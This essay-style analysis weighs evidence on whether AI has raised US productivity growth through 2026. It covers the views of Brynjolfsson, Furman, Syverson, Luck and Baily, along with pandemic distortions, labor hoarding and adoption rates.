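Suppose 80 workers each produce $60 of output an hour and 20 restaurant workers each produce $25. The average is $53 an hour. If the restaurants lay off ten people, the average for those still working rises to about $56, a gain of almost 6 percent, although nobody has become more productive. When the restaurants rehire, the gain disappears.

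This swing misled Brynjolfsson. In a 2021 article with Georgios Petropoulos, quoted by irvingwb, he cited productivity growth of 5.4 percent in the first quarter of that year and argued that it was "not just a blip". They expected a surge to match or surpass the boom of the 1990s, but TFP fell in 2022.

The bet's average is less sensitive to the pandemic because it starts before the jump in productivity and continues past the fall. Syverson avoids the swing by starting in mid-2022, after it had ended, and finds growth of about 2.2 percent a year since then. Together with the average since 2019, this implies that productivity also grew by roughly 2 percent a year between the end of 2019 and mid-2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI cannot explain that earlier growth.

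### Brynjolfsson's "harvest phase"

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the benefits of AI had become visible. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) summarizes his evidence. The government had just cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters still expected GDP to have grown at a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter. If fewer workers than previously estimated had produced the same output, each must have produced more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent in 2025, and said the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

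Brynjolfsson has a business interest in AI. He cofounded Workhelix, which advises businesses on using AI, with McAfee and Daniel Rock, who worked with him on the J-curve. McAfee discloses this in a footnote. This interest is a good reason to check the numbers, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The numbers have weakened since he wrote. The job revision removed 403,000 jobs, or about 0.3 percent of private employment, so it could add only about 0.3 points to productivity growth. The Bureau then lowered its estimate of fourth-quarter output. Ferreira (2026) reports in *US Labor Productivity Growth Slows to 1.8% in Q4 2025* that the Bureau's revised figure for productivity growth in 2025 was 2.1 percent, down from 3.0 percent in 2024. Growth from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025 was 2.5 percent, which is closer to his estimate.

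His claim is also hard to reconcile with his own theory. In the J-curve model, official figures understate TFP growth while investment grows faster than the capital stock, and overstate it only after investment slows. Spending on AI was still growing extremely fast in 2026. If that spending equals 1 percent of output, each recorded dollar comes with one unrecorded dollar of training and reorganization, and investment grows 40 percentage points a year faster than the capital stock, then official figures would understate TFP growth by 0.4 percentage points a year, and the harvest phase would still be some way off.

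Rock's answer, as he told McAfee, is that the AI now raising productivity is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is too new to matter yet. Firms could be benefiting from the older technology while still investing in the newer one. This is consistent with the theory, but it also means that the growth so far is poor evidence of how language models affect productivity.

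Brynjolfsson himself said that several more periods of strong growth were needed to confirm a trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, was not convinced there was a trend. He adapted Solow's remark about computers, writing that "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data".

### Furman's change of view

Jason Furman, the economist whose forecasting tests showed how unreliable past averages are, had been skeptical that AI was affecting national productivity, but he changed his mind in March 2026. The economist Imas summarizes his reasons in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* Productivity had grown by 2.8 percent over one year, 2.5 percent a year over two, and 2.2 percent a year over six. Furman also cited the growing number of studies in which AI raised productivity at individual businesses.

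Furman's comparison over a whole business cycle is his best evidence, because it limits the distortion from the pandemic. Productivity growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019. That is the second-highest rate for any cycle since 1973, behind the cycle that included the internet boom, but only average for the postwar period. The level of productivity was also 2.2 percent higher than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020, so growth exceeded the forecast by less than 0.4 percentage points a year over six years.

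Less than three weeks later, the revision to the fourth quarter lowered his one-year figure to about 2.5 percent. The longer averages hardly changed. They are convincing evidence that growth has improved, but they aren't enough to identify the cause, and Furman said only that AI may be contributing.

### Syverson on timing and sectors

Syverson, who worked on the J-curve with Brynjolfsson, is more cautious about the recent data. He thinks AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration, because growth picked up when AI investment was still tiny compared with the economy. At about the same time, Americans began changing jobs and founding businesses more often, which could have moved workers to more productive firms. AI may have begun to contribute later. By 2025, spending on AI infrastructure was large enough to stand out in national investment figures.

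He then tested whether productivity had improved more in sectors that used more AI. For each sector, he compared the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the share of its businesses using AI in 2025. Information, finance and professional services used AI most, while mining, construction, hotels and restaurants used it least.

Sectors with more AI improved more on average, but the relationship was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retailing was the main exception, because it improved a lot with little AI. Excluding retailing makes the relationship more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson rightly warns against excluding it, because removing the least convenient observation from a small sample can make almost any pattern look stronger.

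Even a strong relationship would be hard to interpret. The sectors that use the most AI were also the ones where employees already used a lot of software and could most easily work from home. Those sectors might have improved after 2019 without AI, and nearly half of Syverson's second period came before ChatGPT was released.

If growth stayed at 2.2 percent instead of 1.5 percent, GDP per person would be 7 percent higher after ten years. Syverson calls this substantial but hardly unprecedented. Earlier general purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points to annual growth for a decade or two, compared with 0.7 points so far in this acceleration.

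### Hoarded workers

Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, offers a more skeptical explanation. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, he argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover sooner. They have since let their workforces shrink relative to output, which raises output per hour only until the surplus is gone.

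Luck calculates that labor input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output has grown at about the same pace. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from about 3 percent a year to 5 percent. He also cites a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts TFP for how hard firms work their staff and equipment, which rose by 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labor productivity rose by about 2.5 percent.

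His comparison of industries is the most direct evidence. He used six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. None of them predicted which industries slowed their growth in hours most after 2022, or where productivity accelerated through 2024. The industries that slowed it most were those that had kept the most surplus workers during the pandemic. These results are good evidence against a large effect of AI before 2025. The Bureau has since added results for 2025 in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, so researchers can extend the test by a year.

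This explanation does not easily account for the longer record, however. If firms merely released workers they had kept on during the pandemic, productivity should have returned to its old path. At the earlier rate of 1.5 percent a year, it would have risen by 10.6 percent between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. It rose by 15.5 percent, which put it more than 4 percent above that path. The explanation could account for the difference only if firms were also overstaffed before the pandemic or are unusually short of workers now.

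Slow growth in hours can have other causes, such as lower immigration. If firms can't find workers and still raise output at the old pace, the productivity gain is real. Hiring was still weak in November 2026, and Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) suggested that this might be holding productivity back, which is nearly the opposite of Luck's reading. Hoarding probably explains part of the productivity growth since 2022. If it were the main cause, that growth should fade soon, but so far it has not.

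### Forecasts that already include AI

In February 2026, although economists still disagreed, the Congressional Budget Office raised its forecast of future productivity growth to allow for AI, the first time it had made such an adjustment. Luck worries that Congress will plan its spending around gains that never arrive. The office estimates that a change of 0.1 percentage points in annual productivity growth shifts federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. Luck calculates that if the part of the acceleration due to slower growth in hours reversed completely, the government would have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more.

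The adjustment is a forecast, so it isn't evidence that AI has already raised productivity. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), by Baily, Byrne and colleagues, makes a more detailed case for later gains. Baily and Byrne both worked on the 2010s measurement debate and concluded that the slowdown was real, so they are not habitual optimists.

They ask whether generative AI is a general purpose technology, and find signs that it is. Its use is spreading, companies have built coding assistants and other products on top of the models, and computing keeps getting cheaper. In 2007, a $349 graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs AI, could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second. In 2024, a $299 one could do 15.1 trillion, so the price of computing fell about 24 percent a year.

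Baily and colleagues also think generative AI may make research more efficient, as the microscope did. That could ease the problem of ideas becoming harder to find. Their evidence for this is thinner. They count patents related to AI, research occupations that use Claude heavily, and about 60 listed companies a quarter that mention AI in connection with research. These figures show that researchers use AI but don't measure whether it helps them discover more.

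They expect a "noteworthy" increase in productivity and give five reasons for caution. Firms may not reorganize, the necessary investment may take decades, companies may build too many data centers, and AI may be poor at discovering scientific laws. The fifth reason, which matters most for interpreting the bet, is that earlier machine learning and other digital technology already contribute to growth, and their contribution may be fading. Generative AI would have to replace that contribution before it could raise growth.

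### Capable AI and small gains

By late 2026, AI agents could often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a full day. Brynjolfsson described a small group of "power users" whose agents finished in hours what used to take weeks. Meanwhile, national productivity was growing about 0.7 points a year faster than in the 2010s, and AI could explain only part of that increase.

Studies that Imas reviews give an idea of how large AI's part might be:

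| Study | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.01 points of TFP growth in 2025 |
| Survey of nearly 750 American finance chiefs | Labor productivity 0.4 to 0.8 percent higher in 2025, depending on the sector |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | Labor productivity up to 1.1–1.3 percent higher in total since ChatGPT's release |
| Survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | No effect on productivity or employment at more than 80 percent of firms over three years |

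If the finance chiefs are right, AI could account for much of the extra growth in 2025, though not for the acceleration in 2022. The St. Louis estimate relies on workers' reports of how much time they saved, and such reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, AI made 16 experienced programmers 19 percent slower, but they believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

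The four explanations that Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered for the paradox of the 2010s can be applied again. The false hopes explanation is harder to defend now that AI does so much valuable work, but Acemoglu still holds a version of it. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and that current models were too unreliable in real work. Mismeasurement is more plausible than it was in the 2010s because AI investment is now large enough for unrecorded training and reorganization to matter.

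AI may help some companies take sales from others, which would explain why those companies gain while the economy barely changes. In field experiments that Imas describes, customer-service chatbots raised an online retailer's sales by 16 percent, but some of those customers would otherwise have bought from another seller. An older study of American firms up to 2018 found that sales grew much faster at firms that invested more in AI, but it found no improvement in their sales per worker or TFP.

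Slow adoption fits the evidence best. About 17 percent of American firms used AI in March 2026, according to the Census Bureau survey that Baily and colleagues cite. McKinsey found 88 percent in 2025, but its sample contains many large corporations. Most use is also light. In a late 2025 Gallup poll, half of American workers had used AI at work, but only 13 percent used it every day. If each of those daily users saved one hour in an eight-hour day and used it to produce more, national output per hour would rise by about 1.6 percent in total, or roughly half a percentage point a year over three years.

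Delay is only part of the explanation, because some limits remain after a firm adopts AI. A programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to attend the same meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code. These limits are a single-job version of the weak links in Jones's model. Gordon's complaint that computers mainly changed office work may also apply to AI. Baily and colleagues cite data showing that occupations with 87.6 percent of American jobs used Claude less than, or about as much as, their share of employment would suggest.

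Light use of AI should limit productivity less as firms train staff and reorganize, but weak links should persist until AI can do the remaining tasks. The finance chiefs expected their gains from AI to roughly double in 2026, to more than 2 percent in finance and other highly skilled services. If they were right, those sectors should stand out in the 2026 productivity figures.
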